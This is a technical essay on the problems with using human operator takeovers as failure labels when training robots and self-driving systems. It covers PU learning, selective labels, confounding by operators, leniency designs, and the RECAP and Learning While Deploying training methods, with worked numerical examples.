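The company also reports that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. Better robots probably explain much of this. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17% even though the average trip became 17% longer. But reduced supervision may also explain part of the fall, because operators who watch less have fewer chances to step in. The robots cover 99.2% of their distance without intervention, and that figure would include the distance covered by a robot that crossed on a red light without anyone noticing.

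Some robotaxi fleets have even fewer remote staff per vehicle. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They answer questions that the cars send but don't continuously monitor any car. Aurora's driverless trucks also request help when they need it, according to Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). A quiet stretch is just as ambiguous in these fleets. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies, and all of them refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

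### Lapses of attention

An operator's attention can drift even with only one robot to watch. Seeing Machines' *Takeover Context Matters* warns of growing inattention among drivers who use assistance systems, but it gives no rate, and the company has a commercial interest because it sells driver monitoring. If an operator is as distracted as the remote supervisors in the Newcastle truck study, a slipping carton may fall before the operator reacts.

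The shape-placing study with 60 people suggests that under good conditions people miss at most about one failure in nine, even allowing for the doubts about its table. But its sessions were short and failures were common, while fleet operators work much longer shifts and may see very few failures. People tend to miss rare events more often the longer they watch, which psychologists call "vigilance decrement", although the shape-placing study found the opposite.

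Companies expect lapses in attention. May Mobility's reply to Senator Markey describes a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, and Tesla's describes software that detects inattention. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks. These precautions should help, but they don't measure how many failures go unnoticed.

### Takeovers as incomplete labels

Machine-learning researchers call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data, or PU learning. In fleet data, a "positive" is a failure. Takeovers identify some failures, while the remaining data mix sound behaviour with failures that nobody marked. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) gives an example from ecology, where places without a recorded sighting of a species are unlabelled because the species may live there unseen. Similarly, a medical record without a diagnosis doesn't prove the patient is healthy.

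PU learning usually assumes that every positive label is correct. Precautionary takeovers break that assumption, so engineers would have to remove them first. The following example assumes that engineers have removed them.

Suppose a log covers 1,000 stretches of operation, and 50 of them contain a failure. Operators watch 40% of the stretches, regardless of what happens in them, and notice 80% of the failures in the stretches they watch.

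| | Failures | Sound stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Watched, with a takeover | 16 | 0 |
| Watched, without a takeover | 4 | 380 |
| Not watched | 30 | 570 |

There are 16 takeovers and 34 missed failures. If a training method counts all 984 uncorrected stretches as acceptable, only 3.5% of those labels are wrong, but the method has mislabelled 68% of the failures.

A method that copies acceptable behaviour may work well with 3.5% bad data, but learning to recognise failures is harder because the data contain about two failures marked acceptable for every one marked bad.

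### Dividing by the chance of a label

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proposed a simple correction. It assumes that every failure has the same chance, c, of receiving a label. In the example, c is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. For a situation x,

P(takeover | x) = c · P(failure | x)

Engineers can therefore train an ordinary classifier to predict takeovers and divide its output by c. If c is 0.32 and operators take over in 16% of cases where the robot holds a carton by one corner, the estimated failure rate for that grip is 0.16 / 0.32, or 50%.

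The hard part is finding c. Elkan and Noto average the classifier's predictions over held-out labelled examples. This works if failures and sound behaviour never look alike, since the predicted chance of a takeover is then c for every failure. Without such an assumption, we can't determine c from the log. Suppose operators take over in 32% of one-corner grips. These grips might always fail, with operators catching 32% of the failures, or only 32% might fail, with operators catching them all. As Bekker and colleagues point out, both explanations fit the same data.

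If operators miss failures at random, correcting for the misses divides every observed failure rate by the same constant, so the same situations still look worst. Given enough data, a method that only has to rank actions can still rank them correctly without the correction, which is consistent with RIFT's tolerance of randomly missed takeovers. The correction matters more when engineers need the failure rate itself, such as when deciding whether a robot can work unsupervised.

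### Failures that are easier to miss

The correction fails when the chance that a failure gets labeled varies. Suppose the shelf robot can place cartons in two ways. The quick way drops 10% of them, and operators notice 80% of the drops. The slow way puts 20% of them upside down, and operators notice only 10% of those.

Operators then take over in 8% of quick placements and 2% of slow ones. Dividing both by 0.32 gives estimated failure rates of 25% and 6%, so the robot learns to prefer the method that fails twice as often. Each kind of failure needs its own divisor. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) states the general relation, in which the constant c becomes a function e(x) that varies with the situation:

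P(takeover | x) = e(x) · P(failure | x)

The chance that a case gets labelled varies in other fields too. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) describes the assumption of a constant chance as rarely realistic in clinical settings, partly because patients whose disease becomes apparent early are more likely to have a recorded diagnosis.

In Bekker and colleagues' account, the chance that a positive example gets labeled may depend on recorded attributes, such as the hour. In a harder case, it also depends on how clearly positive the example is, even among examples with the same attributes. Their example is a moderately interesting web page that someone likes on some days but not on others. An operator might likewise intervene over a slightly crooked carton one day and let it pass the next.

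They weight each label by 1/e when the attributes are recorded. The next table splits the earlier example into two shifts of 500 stretches each. Operators watch 70% of the day shift and 10% of the night shift, and still notice 80% of the failures that happen while they are watching.

| Shift | e | Actual failures | Takeovers | Estimate using c = 0.32 | Estimate using each shift's e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
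| Day | 0.56 | 25 | 14 | 44 | 25 |
| Night | 0.08 | 25 | 2 | 6 | 25 |

With a single value of e, the total number of failures is right, but the robot appears seven times as likely to fail by day as by night. With separate values for day and night, each night takeover counts as 12.5 failures. The method also adds a copy of that stretch to the acceptable data with a weight of −11.5, to offset the failures hidden there. Bekker and colleagues prove that if the values of e are correct, the weighted training loss equals, on average, the loss with complete labels.

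However, this estimate depends on very few night takeovers, and one more would raise it from 25 failures to 37.5. It is also sensitive to errors in e, so if engineers used 0.04 for the night shift instead of 0.08, they would estimate 50 failures.

Learning e from the log requires another assumption, because a low takeover rate can mean either few failures or little attention. Bekker and colleagues assume that e depends on fewer attributes than failure does. If e depends only on the shift, engineers can estimate a constant for each shift, although they still need an assumption such as Elkan and Noto's within each one. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* warns that e and the chance of failure are hard to separate when the features they depend on are correlated. For example, poor light may make a robot more likely to fail and an operator less likely to notice.

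*PUe* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate e, the probability that a failure is labelled, and normalises the resulting weights. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* relies instead on a new assumption about how labels arise. But no weighting can recover a kind of failure that operators never notice, because it produces no takeovers to weight.

### When the robot decides who looks

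Robot-gated systems can create this problem even when the operators are attentive. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, describe a method in which the software calls a person when either of two scores is high:

- Novelty, like HG-DAgger's "doubt", is the disagreement among several policies, here trained on different samples of the human data.
- Risk is 1 minus a learned estimate of the robot's chance of completing the task, with later success counting for less.

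Engineers choose a budget for help requests, and the software sets the thresholds to match. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is the value that 1% of the robot's past situations exceeded. Ten people tested the method by supervising three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best algorithm, the robots performed 80% better and the people performed 58% better.

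This uses limited attention well, but the budget sets the number of requests regardless of how often the robot fails. With a 1% budget, the two scores together trigger requests in at most about 2% of situations like those the robot has already visited. If the robot fails in 5% of them, most failures lead to no request, even if the scores rank the situations perfectly.

The scores also depend on what the robot has learned. Suppose the demonstrations show cartons with labels facing left, but the shop later decides labels should face right. The policies all agree on facing left, and the estimated chance of success is high, so the robot makes the mistake without calling anyone. Hoque and colleagues warn that the risk score is reliable only near situations in the training data. The novelty score covers unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't help when a situation looks familiar and the right action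 has changed.

*Reward-DAgger* (2026) monitors task progress with a separate general-purpose model, so it depends less on the policy's own confidence. It still misses a failure if that model misclassifies the failure as progress.

In such systems, e is high where the software detects trouble and close to zero where it doesn't. More data won't reveal the software's confident mistakes if the same software keeps deciding when a person looks.

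Waymo's cars in Austin show how a separate observer can find failures. School Transportation News reports that the city's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district's bus drivers had reported no problems with Waymo. After an incident in Atlanta, the district reviewed its footage and found 20 illegal passes since August 2025. FOX 7 Austin doesn't say whether the cars had asked for help, so these weren't necessarily confident mistakes.

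A person's explicit approval can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No" although the red lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past. These preliminary findings are from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A training method that treated the agent's answer as correct would have labelled the illegal pass as approved.

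A request for help is not a failure label either. In its reply to Senator Markey, Waymo states that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers.

### Recording attention and watching at random

The simplest fix is to log the operator's attention. Software can record which robot was on the operator's screen, and an eye tracker can show whether the operator was looking at it. May Mobility already records its remote staff's screens for training and to improve operations. In the example, adding such data to the robot's log would split the 984 uncorrected stretches into 384 that were watched, of which 1% are failures, and 600 that were unwatched, of which 5% are failures.

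Engineers can then leave the unwatched stretches unlabelled. Operators caught 16 of the 20 failures in the remaining 400 stretches, so the share of failures that are mislabelled drops from 68% to 20%, but 570 sound stretches also lose their labels.

How to handle unwatched stretches depends on the training method. IWR and Sirius would stop copying them, and EIL would no longer require the actions in them to score as good enough. RLIF would have to leave them out, because its reward of 0 acts as a label, but PVP could keep them. Unsupervised runs can also supply failure labels if software detects the failure, as LfDI does with crashes.

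To learn what happens in data that would otherwise go unlabelled, fleets can have operators watch randomly chosen robots at random times, or have reviewers check randomly chosen recordings. Random selection gives confident mistakes the same chance of being checked as hesitant ones. It doesn't make an upside-down carton easier to spot, although a reviewer can pause and replay the recording.

Random review also gives an estimate of c. If reviewers check 200 of the 1,000 stretches and recognise every failure, they should find about 10 failures, about 3 of which had led to a takeover. But the sample is small, and they could easily find anywhere from 4 to 16 failures.

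The sample has to include periods without interventions or help requests. Tesla assesses its remote staff by auditing a random sample of help requests, according to its reply to the senator. Reviewers can use those audits to check whether an operator answered correctly, but not to find mistakes that didn't trigger a request.

Purely random review takes a lot of work when failures are rare. If one stretch in 10,000 contains a failure, reviewers have to check about 10,000 stretches to find one. They can check suspicious stretches more often, as long as they know the review rates. For example, they might review half of the stretches that contain a sudden stop and 1% of all others. Each failure they find then counts as 2 in the first group and 100 in the second. This is the same weighting by 1/e, except that engineers set the chance of review themselves instead of estimating it from the log.

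## Why are intervention labels confounded as well as noisy?

Engineers can set the chance of review, but not the chance of a takeover, which depends on who is on shift, what that person can see and hear, and how cautious they are. If these factors are linked to where the robot works, which software it runs or how well it performs, the policy can learn false associations from the labels.

Random errors do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose shelf operators sometimes knock the controls by accident, equally often whatever the robot is doing. With enough runs, loose grips still lead to more takeovers than firm ones. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* separates this kind of random label noise from label bias, in which the errors are systematic, as when doctors regularly overdiagnose a disease. With random noise, a model needs more data to perform equally well.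 It also performs better than its test results suggest, because some correct predictions are counted as mistakes when the test labels are wrong. More data doesn't reduce label bias, because each new batch contains the same systematic errors.

The robot's behaviour affects both failure and takeovers. If these were the only causal links, a takeover would be an imperfect but unbiased sign of failure. However, facts missing from the log, such as a cracking sound, can also affect both, which introduces bias. Another source of bias is the work schedule, which affects the operator, whose habits affect takeovers, as well as the site and software version, which affect failure. The takeover also affects the recorded outcome, because the operator changes how the run ends.

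### Context missing from the log

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who can hear car horns while the dataset contains only images. A model trained on those images can only associate the driver's reaction with something visible.

Suppose a shop keeps its jam jars on the bottom shelf. The operator hears glass crack and takes over in one of every ten grips there, and never takes over elsewhere. The robot has no microphone, so a model trained on its data learns that the bottom shelf is risky. Its forecasts are correct while the jars stay there, but using them to guide a policy would wrongly discourage good grips on that shelf. If the shop moves the jars higher, the model will also fail to predict the cracks.

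Such gaps occur in real driving data. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, reviewers watched video of 749 safety-critical takeovers from a slightly larger version of ADAS-TO. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly closing in on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those 323, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. A model trained only on the signals would have a poor record of what the driver was reacting to. These takeovers were unusually dangerous, so the share may differ for ordinary ones.

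Sometimes the context that explains an intervention is in the log but not in the model's input. The operators in *Q-OIL* tended to take over after progress had stalled or reversed over several steps. A model whose input is a single frame can't detect this, and may learn to associate the intervention with whatever the frame happens to contain.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes facts that only the expert notices from disturbances that nobody notices. A policy that remembers the run so far can infer some of what only the expert knows. For the hidden disturbances, the method uses the earlier part of each run as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the current situation but is unrelated to the current disturbance. The method outperformed earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks, but it learns from demonstrations,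 so those results don't show how well it would handle takeovers.

### Uneven mixes of operators

Suppose a cautious operator takes over in 20% of runs and a tolerant one in 5%, whichever version of the software is running. At first, each supervises half of the runs. Then the company releases a new version and, in the same month, gives the tolerant operator 80% of the runs.

| | Cautious operator's share of runs | Cautious operator takes over | Tolerant operator takes over | Fleet's takeover rate |
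|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50% | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| New version, equally good | 20% | 20% | 5% | 8.0% |
| New version, worse | 20% | 25% | 7% | 10.6% |

The rate falls from 12.5% to 8% with no change in the policy. In the last row, the fleet's rate falls even though both operators take over more often than before.

Logging more runs reduces the noise but doesn't remove the confounding. Chance typically moves a rate of 12.5% by about 1.7 percentage points with 400 runs, and by about 0.17 with 40,000. The 4.5-point drop caused by staffing stays the same size, so more data only makes the false improvement look more certain.

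The operators' rates are invented, but large gaps between operators do occur. Ai and colleagues report that when three people trained a robot arm to hang a mug, one of them was in control for about twice as much of the first round as either of the others.

The mix also distorts training labels. Suppose the cautious operator always works in a shop that sells blue cartons, and the tolerant operator in a shop that sells white ones. Even if the robot handles both equally well, the log will contain four times as many takeovers per run for blue cartons. A policy trained on those labels can learn that a good grip is wrong for anything blue.

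*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that even if the staff never changes, their growing trust can lower the disengagement rate over time. This makes software versions hard to compare. People's ability to supervise also changes as the software develops, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which rejects the disengagement rate as an indicator of safety. For robots, Gao and colleagues point out that fewer interventions don't necessarily mean improvement if failures increase.

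Operators can also influence one another's labels, because each person corrects a robot that the others have helped to train. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) measured this with scripted users in simulation. When one user was present, the others intervened in somewhat different places and for different reasons, but not more often. The difference disappeared when each user completed all their sessions in one block. For full takeovers, this influence was small compared with the staffing effect in the invented example above.

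### Takeovers that hide the outcome

When the shelf operator grabs the slipping carton at 24 seconds, nobody finds out whether it would have fallen. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions: if the judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether that person would have failed to return. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) makes the more general point that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process that system is supposed to improve.

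De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) formalize the problem in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Engineers want P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y given the recorded features X. A model trained on known outcomes instead estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that someone made the decision that allows the outcome to be observed. For a robot, that is the decision not to intervene.

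Suppose an operator supervises 1,000 runs, takes over in the 100 that look riskiest, and sees 18 failures among the other 900, a failure rate of 2%. If 60 of the 100 interrupted runs would have failed, the policy's real failure rate is 7.8%. If engineers count every takeover as a failure, they get 11.8%. From the log alone, the real rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%, and a million runs with the same proportions would leave that range just as wide. Counterfactual replay can estimate how the interrupted runs would have ended, but its estimates are only as good as the simulator's predictions.

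When an operator takes over a run before it fails, the run is censored, meaning that observation stops before the event being studied. The commonly used Kaplan–Meier estimator assumes that censored runs would have had the same failure risk as those still under observation. Takeovers violate this assumption because operators interrupt the runs that look likely to fail, which makes the censoring informative. Suppose 100 robots are working and 10 are about to drop a carton. Operators stop nine of them, and the tenth drops its carton. The estimator then gives a risk of about 1%, although the actual risk without takeovers would have been 10%.

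*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* discusses informative censoring in the seconds after a takeover. It measures how long a car takes to stop closing in on the vehicle ahead or regain its earlier safety margin. Of 2,031 cases, 1,021 reached that point under observation, while 772 ended early because tracking of the vehicle ahead was lost. The estimated median time was 2.1 seconds, but the paper warns that these tracking losses may depend on how dangerous the situation was. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) avoids the issue by treating each disengagement as the event of interest, so it measures how often disengagements happen rather than how often the cars would fail.

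The missing outcomes affect tests as well as training. *ValueFormer* (2026) describes a failure detector for a sandwich-making robot. When the researchers added intervention labels to their manual annotations, the share of mistakes the detector flagged before the operator reacted rose from 35% to 95%, at the same false-alarm rate. But the test also used takeovers to define mistakes, so it measured agreement with where the operator intervened, as the paper acknowledges.

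*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) handles this more carefully in a medical setting, predicting neurological recovery when treatment decisions determine which patients have a known outcome. It uses standard tests for the certain cases and experts' guesses about what would have happened for the uncertain ones. Fleets could similarly report results separately for interrupted and uninterrupted runs.

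### Comparing strict and tolerant operators

Differences between operators confound the labels, but they can also supply some of the missing outcomes. If a tolerant operator lets a run continue when a cautious operator would usually take over, the data record how that run ends. Economists call this a leniency design. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains its use with judges, patent examiners and doctors.

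Suppose a company assigns 1,000 runs at random to each of the two operators:

| | Cautious operator | Tolerant operator |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 200 | 50 |
| Uncorrected runs that failed | 10 | 70 |
| Uncorrected runs that succeeded | 790 | 880 |

Random assignment makes the two sets of runs alike apart from chance. The tolerant operator let 150 more runs continue and saw 60 more failures, so about 60 of the cautious operator's 150 extra takeovers (40%) prevented a failure. The other 90 or so were precautionary. With samples of this size, chance could easily make the 40% estimate about 13 percentage points too high or too low.

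Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction procedure uses such differences to compare a predictive model with human decision-makers. Here, engineers would start with the tolerant operator's 950 uncorrected runs, whose outcomes they know. They would remove the 150 the model rates riskiest, which leaves 800, the same number that the cautious operator left uncorrected. If fewer than 10 of those 800 runs failed, the model was better than the cautious operator at choosing which runs to stop. The procedure can't test a model that would stop fewer runs than the tolerant operator.

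The 40% estimate requires three assumptions:

- Assignment is random, or as good as random among operators on the same site and shift.
- The choice of operator affects the outcome only through takeovers. This fails if the cautious operator also tidies the shelf before each run.
- The cautious operator would stop every run that the tolerant one stops.

The last assumption means that operators rank runs by risk in the same order and differ only in the level of risk at which they intervene. Differences in skill can violate this assumption. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite an estimate that skill explains about 40% of the variation in leniency among radiologists. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, novices and more experienced people reacted to different signs of trouble, so they may well have ranked the same situations differently. If operators' rankings differ enough, the estimate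 can even have the wrong sign.

Evidence from courts is mixed. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) tested the design's assumptions on court data and rejected them for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe research on panels of judges, whose rankings differed, but too little to cause substantial bias. Fleets could check for such differences more easily than most courts, because several operators can watch the same recording.

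The 40% applies only to runs that one operator would stop and the other wouldn't. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when the comparison gives the failure rate for all runs of a given recorded type:

P(failure) = Cov(D·Y, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

Here Cov is the covariance, Z is the operator, D is 1 if the operator leaves the robot alone, and Y is 1 if the run fails. The formula holds only if the unrecorded factors that change how much operators disagree are unrelated to the chance of failure. In the example, it gives 0.06 / 0.15, or 40%, but the overall failure rate must be between 7% and 12%, because the tolerant operator's runs include 70 failures and 50 unknown outcomes.

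The condition fails because operators agree on obviously fine runs but disagree on doubtful ones. Chen and colleagues therefore also derive bounds and train classifiers that allow for the whole range between them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives partial answers for cases where the decision-maker knows more than the record contains.

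No published work appears to apply leniency designs or contraction to takeovers of robots or vehicles. These methods would suit a robot that does little harm when it drops a carton better than they would suit a car, because they rely on failures that actually happen when a more tolerant operator does not intervene.

### Trusting labels where operators agree

In some situations, such as when an arm swings towards a glass jar, every operator stops the robot, so the data don't show how the run would have ended. Weighting can't help, because there are no uncorrected runs of this kind to give more weight.

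De-Arteaga and colleagues propose accepting the experts' judgement in such cases. Their method first trains a model to predict the human decision. Wherever the predicted chance of seeing the outcome is below a small limit, which they set at 5%, the method treats the human decision as the true label. If robot operators almost always stop a certain movement, for example, engineers would label that movement a failure even though no jar ever broke. Everywhere else, the method uses known outcomes as labels and weights them to correct for the remaining selection.

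A test of the method used data from a child-maltreatment hotline, with only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Officials learn the outcome only if a call worker sends the case for investigation. On the real data, the method made no difference to overall performance, probably because workers confidently rejected few cases. It helped considerably on data altered so that confident rejections were always correct. The method therefore works if its assumption is true, but the experiment doesn't show that experts who agree are usually right.

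Operators can agree because they share a habit. In the commuter study by Schwager and colleagues, most corrections on straight roads made the car exceed the speed limit. If nearly every driver sped up this way on some stretch of road, the method would label driving at the limit as a failure. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), which extends the approach, reports outperforming the other methods in its simulations except in the approach's own failure mode. Operators can also appear to agree when the same person always supervises a site. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the method doesn't address hidden context, and it too seems to have no published application to robots or vehicles.

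### Random assignment, reweighting and identifiers

Random assignment fixes the staffing example. If the company runs both versions in the same weeks and a scheduler assigns operators to runs at random, each version gets about the same mix of operators, and equally good versions have similar takeover rates. The company should also hide the version from operators, since people may be more lenient with software they expect to be better. An on-site operator can't supervise a randomly chosen shop, but the company can randomise which version runs there each day. Randomisation does nothing about sounds the robot can't record, and it helps with missing outcomes only through comparisons like the one above.

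If the data already exist, engineers can reweight them to a common mix. In the staffing example, each of the cautious operator's runs with the new version gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and each of the tolerant operator's gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The new version's rate is then 12.5%, the same as the old one's. Reweighting fails if the cautious operator left before the new version arrived, because that operator has no runs with it to weight.

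Engineers can also add operator and site identifiers to the model's inputs, so that it can attribute a high takeover rate to a person instead of to blue cartons. This works only if operators move between sites. If the cautious operator has worked at only one site, the model can't separate the effect of caution from that of a difficult site, and attributing the takeovers to the operator could hide real failures.

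Operator identifiers can also do harm when engineers use the model. They make takeovers easier to predict because nervous operators take over more often, but a nervous operator doesn't make the robot more likely to fail. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* questions whether extra data always improves a prediction when the label is a stand-in for the real outcome. To score behaviour, engineers should set the operator identifier to the same value for every run, or average the scores over a fixed mix of operators.

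Identifiers make it possible to find and delete one operator's bad labels, but deletion may not undo their effect on the policy. Pathak and Krishna compared the repaired policy with the one that would have resulted had that operator never taken part. When operators took over completely, retraining on the others' data in one pass left the two policies 1.3 times as far apart as random training variation would explain. When the software instead repeated the remaining sessions in their original order, the policies were as close as that variation allowed. When operators only nudged the robot, no method fully worked, because the others' recorded corrections included part of the robot's own action, which the removed operator had helped to shape.

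Pathak and Krishna also tested whether they could use the log to identify whose labels were to blame. When one of three users was clearly harmful, they identified that user in at least 85% of runs. With six users whose preferences were random, a ranking based on the log was no more accurate than a count of each person's corrections.

### When the relevant context is in the log

Confounding does little harm if the log contains the confounding factors and the training method uses them. Among runs with the same recorded context, the decision to take over then carries no further information about how the run would have ended. The operator, site, shift and software version are easy to record. Gao and colleagues also recommend logging what triggered each takeover, the policy's proposed action alongside the executed one, and the outcome. They count a run that succeeds after a takeover as assisted,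 even if the robot finishes alone. The drivers' spoken notes in the commuter study show that people can add reasons that sensors don't record, but someone has to explain every takeover.

Even unrecorded context sometimes does little harm. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, 2022) considers tasks in which the history of a run gradually reveals what the expert knew from the start. Methods that train in situations the learner creates, as DAgger does, can use that history to eventually match the expert. Methods that train only on the expert's runs did worse on several control tasks with access to the history than without it, because they treat the learner's earlier mistakes as if the expert had made them. A shelf robot that can't hear glass crack might likewise learn to recognise the damage from how the carton moves over the next few seconds.

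*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test for whether a learner can imitate an expert that has different sensors. Engineers apply the test to a causal diagram of the task, so they have to know which hidden factors exist and what those factors affect.

This defence is therefore strong for staffing and software versions, but weaker for things an operator notices but doesn't report. Nobody can prove from a log that it contains every relevant factor. If operators always stop an arm that swings towards a glass jar, even a complete record of each swing doesn't show whether the arm would have hit the jar.

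## How do fleets use intervention data today, and do their policies improve?

Fleets can rely less on takeovers as failure labels if people also judge how each run ends. Three large robot-arm systems published in 2025 and 2026 do this, and none of them labels the robot's behaviour as bad just because an operator took over. A fourth system, which drives in simulation, labels the second before each takeover as bad, but fixed rules trigger its takeovers. All four train vision-language-action models, which produce actions from camera images and a written instruction.

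### RECAP: scoring the robot's steps by results

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method the company Physical Intelligence used to train robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. The robot attempts the task many times, and an expert operator watches some attempts and corrects mistakes. People also judge whether each run succeeded.

That judgement sets the reward for every step. Each step costs 1, except that the last step costs nothing if the run succeeded and a large constant if it failed. A value function V learns to predict the total from the images and the instruction. For a run that is sure to succeed, V is therefore minus the number of steps left. The software then computes the advantage of an action, which is how much better things went over the next N steps than V had predicted:

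A = rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(sₜ₊ₙ) − V(sₜ)

Suppose V is −380 when the shelf robot reaches for a carton. Ten steps after a firm grip, V is −370, so the advantage is −10 − 370 + 380 = 0. Ten steps after a bad grip, V is −430, because slipping cartons usually take longer to handle, and the advantage is −60.

During training, the software adds "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input if the advantage is above a threshold set for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns to imitate both kinds of action and to tell them apart. When it controls a robot, it always receives "Advantage: positive".

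The takeover doesn't directly affect how the robot's steps are scored. If V can recognise a bad grip, the grip itself gets the low score, however late the operator steps in, and nobody has to choose a pre-intervention window. Steps in an uncorrected stretch get positive and negative labels in the same way, so they aren't assumed to be good just because the operator didn't intervene.

RECAP makes an exception for corrections, labeling them all positive without using V. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well. The many unhelpful corrections in *Q-OIL* cast doubt on that assumption, although its participants may have been less skilled than Physical Intelligence's operators. Amin and colleagues also acknowledge that takeovers are disruptive, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections don't improve subtler qualities such as speed. They use corrections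 mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself.

Training on data from the robots more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Three of the experiments used different mixes of data, each over two rounds:

| Task | Data per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 autonomous runs | 50% more successes per hour |
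| Folding one T-shirt, collar up | 600 autonomous runs | 97% success |
| Assembling boxes | 600 autonomous runs, 360 with an operator ready to correct | Twice as many successes per hour |

RECAP can therefore improve a policy without corrections, at least when the policy already succeeds fairly often. On box assembly, a longer task, success per hour fell after the first round before doubling. Corrections may have helped there, but the main experiments did not include a box-assembly policy trained without them.

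### Learning While Deploying: takeovers as ordinary data

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on 16 two-armed robots. Four of its eight tasks were grocery jobs, such as restocking a freezer. The other four were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, which took three to five minutes each. Training began with 652 hours of earlier recordings and continued for four hours while the fleet worked, which added about 60 robot-hours.

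Operators could take over when they judged that a run needed correcting. The software stored their actions in the same form as the robot's. The reward was 1 at the end of a successful run and 0 at every other step, regardless of who was in control. Takeovers therefore carried no penalty, and neither corrections nor uncorrected stretches earned extra reward.

The software didn't automatically count human-controlled steps as good, either. The earlier recordings included 188 hours of "play", in which people deliberately explored ways to fail, and the software treated all of it as unsuccessful.

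The method uses these rewards to learn a value Q(s, a) for each short sequence of actions a in situation s. It trains Q to match the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. It sets that next value by estimating the range of Q among the actions recorded in such situations and taking a point towards the upper end, so a few good actions can raise it. Training then moves the policy towards actions with a high Q while keeping it close to a policy cloned from demonstrations.

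During the online stage, Wang and colleagues computed the target by looking only one action sequence ahead. Looking further ahead worked less well, possibly because the longer span could begin with the robot's actions and end with an operator's.

When an operator rescues a run, the reward rule can give the robot's mistake almost the same value as a good action. Suppose the shelf episode ends in success after the rescue. With a discount of 0.9999 per step, the bad grip, with 400 steps to go, gets a value of 0.96 from this episode, while a firm grip followed by 300 trouble-free steps gets 0.97. If nobody had intervened and the run had failed, the bad grip would have got 0. The value of 0.96 is about right if the robot can learn the operator's rescue, but far too high if it can't. RECAP has the same problem if the people judging runs count rescued ones as successes, because the bad grip is then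 penalized for some extra time instead of getting the large penalty for failure.

The table shows average scores out of 1. The averages for the grocery tasks follow from the published score for each task.

| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, before the online stage | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
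| Learning While Deploying, after it | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The final 0.95 combines two measures, so it is not a 95% success rate, though it is often read as one. A grocery run either succeeds or fails, while a long run gets credit for each of its five to eight stages, with half credit for a stage that needed one retry. A seven-stage run that fails one stage still scores 0.86.

The policy's score improved from 0.88 to 0.95 while the fleet worked. But the 60 robot-hours included both the robots' own runs and the operators' corrections, and the published ablations change the value function rather than removing the corrections. For example, replacing the estimated range of values with a single number lowered the final score to 0.88.

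RECAP and HG-DAgger both scored 0.85, though the comparison is rough. RECAP learned here from two rounds of autonomous runs, each about 60 robot-hours, while HG-DAgger had about 60 hours that included corrections. Outcome labels without corrections therefore did about as well as corrections without outcome-based values, but used twice the robot time. This version of HG-DAgger also trained on the robots' own steps, which the original method discards.

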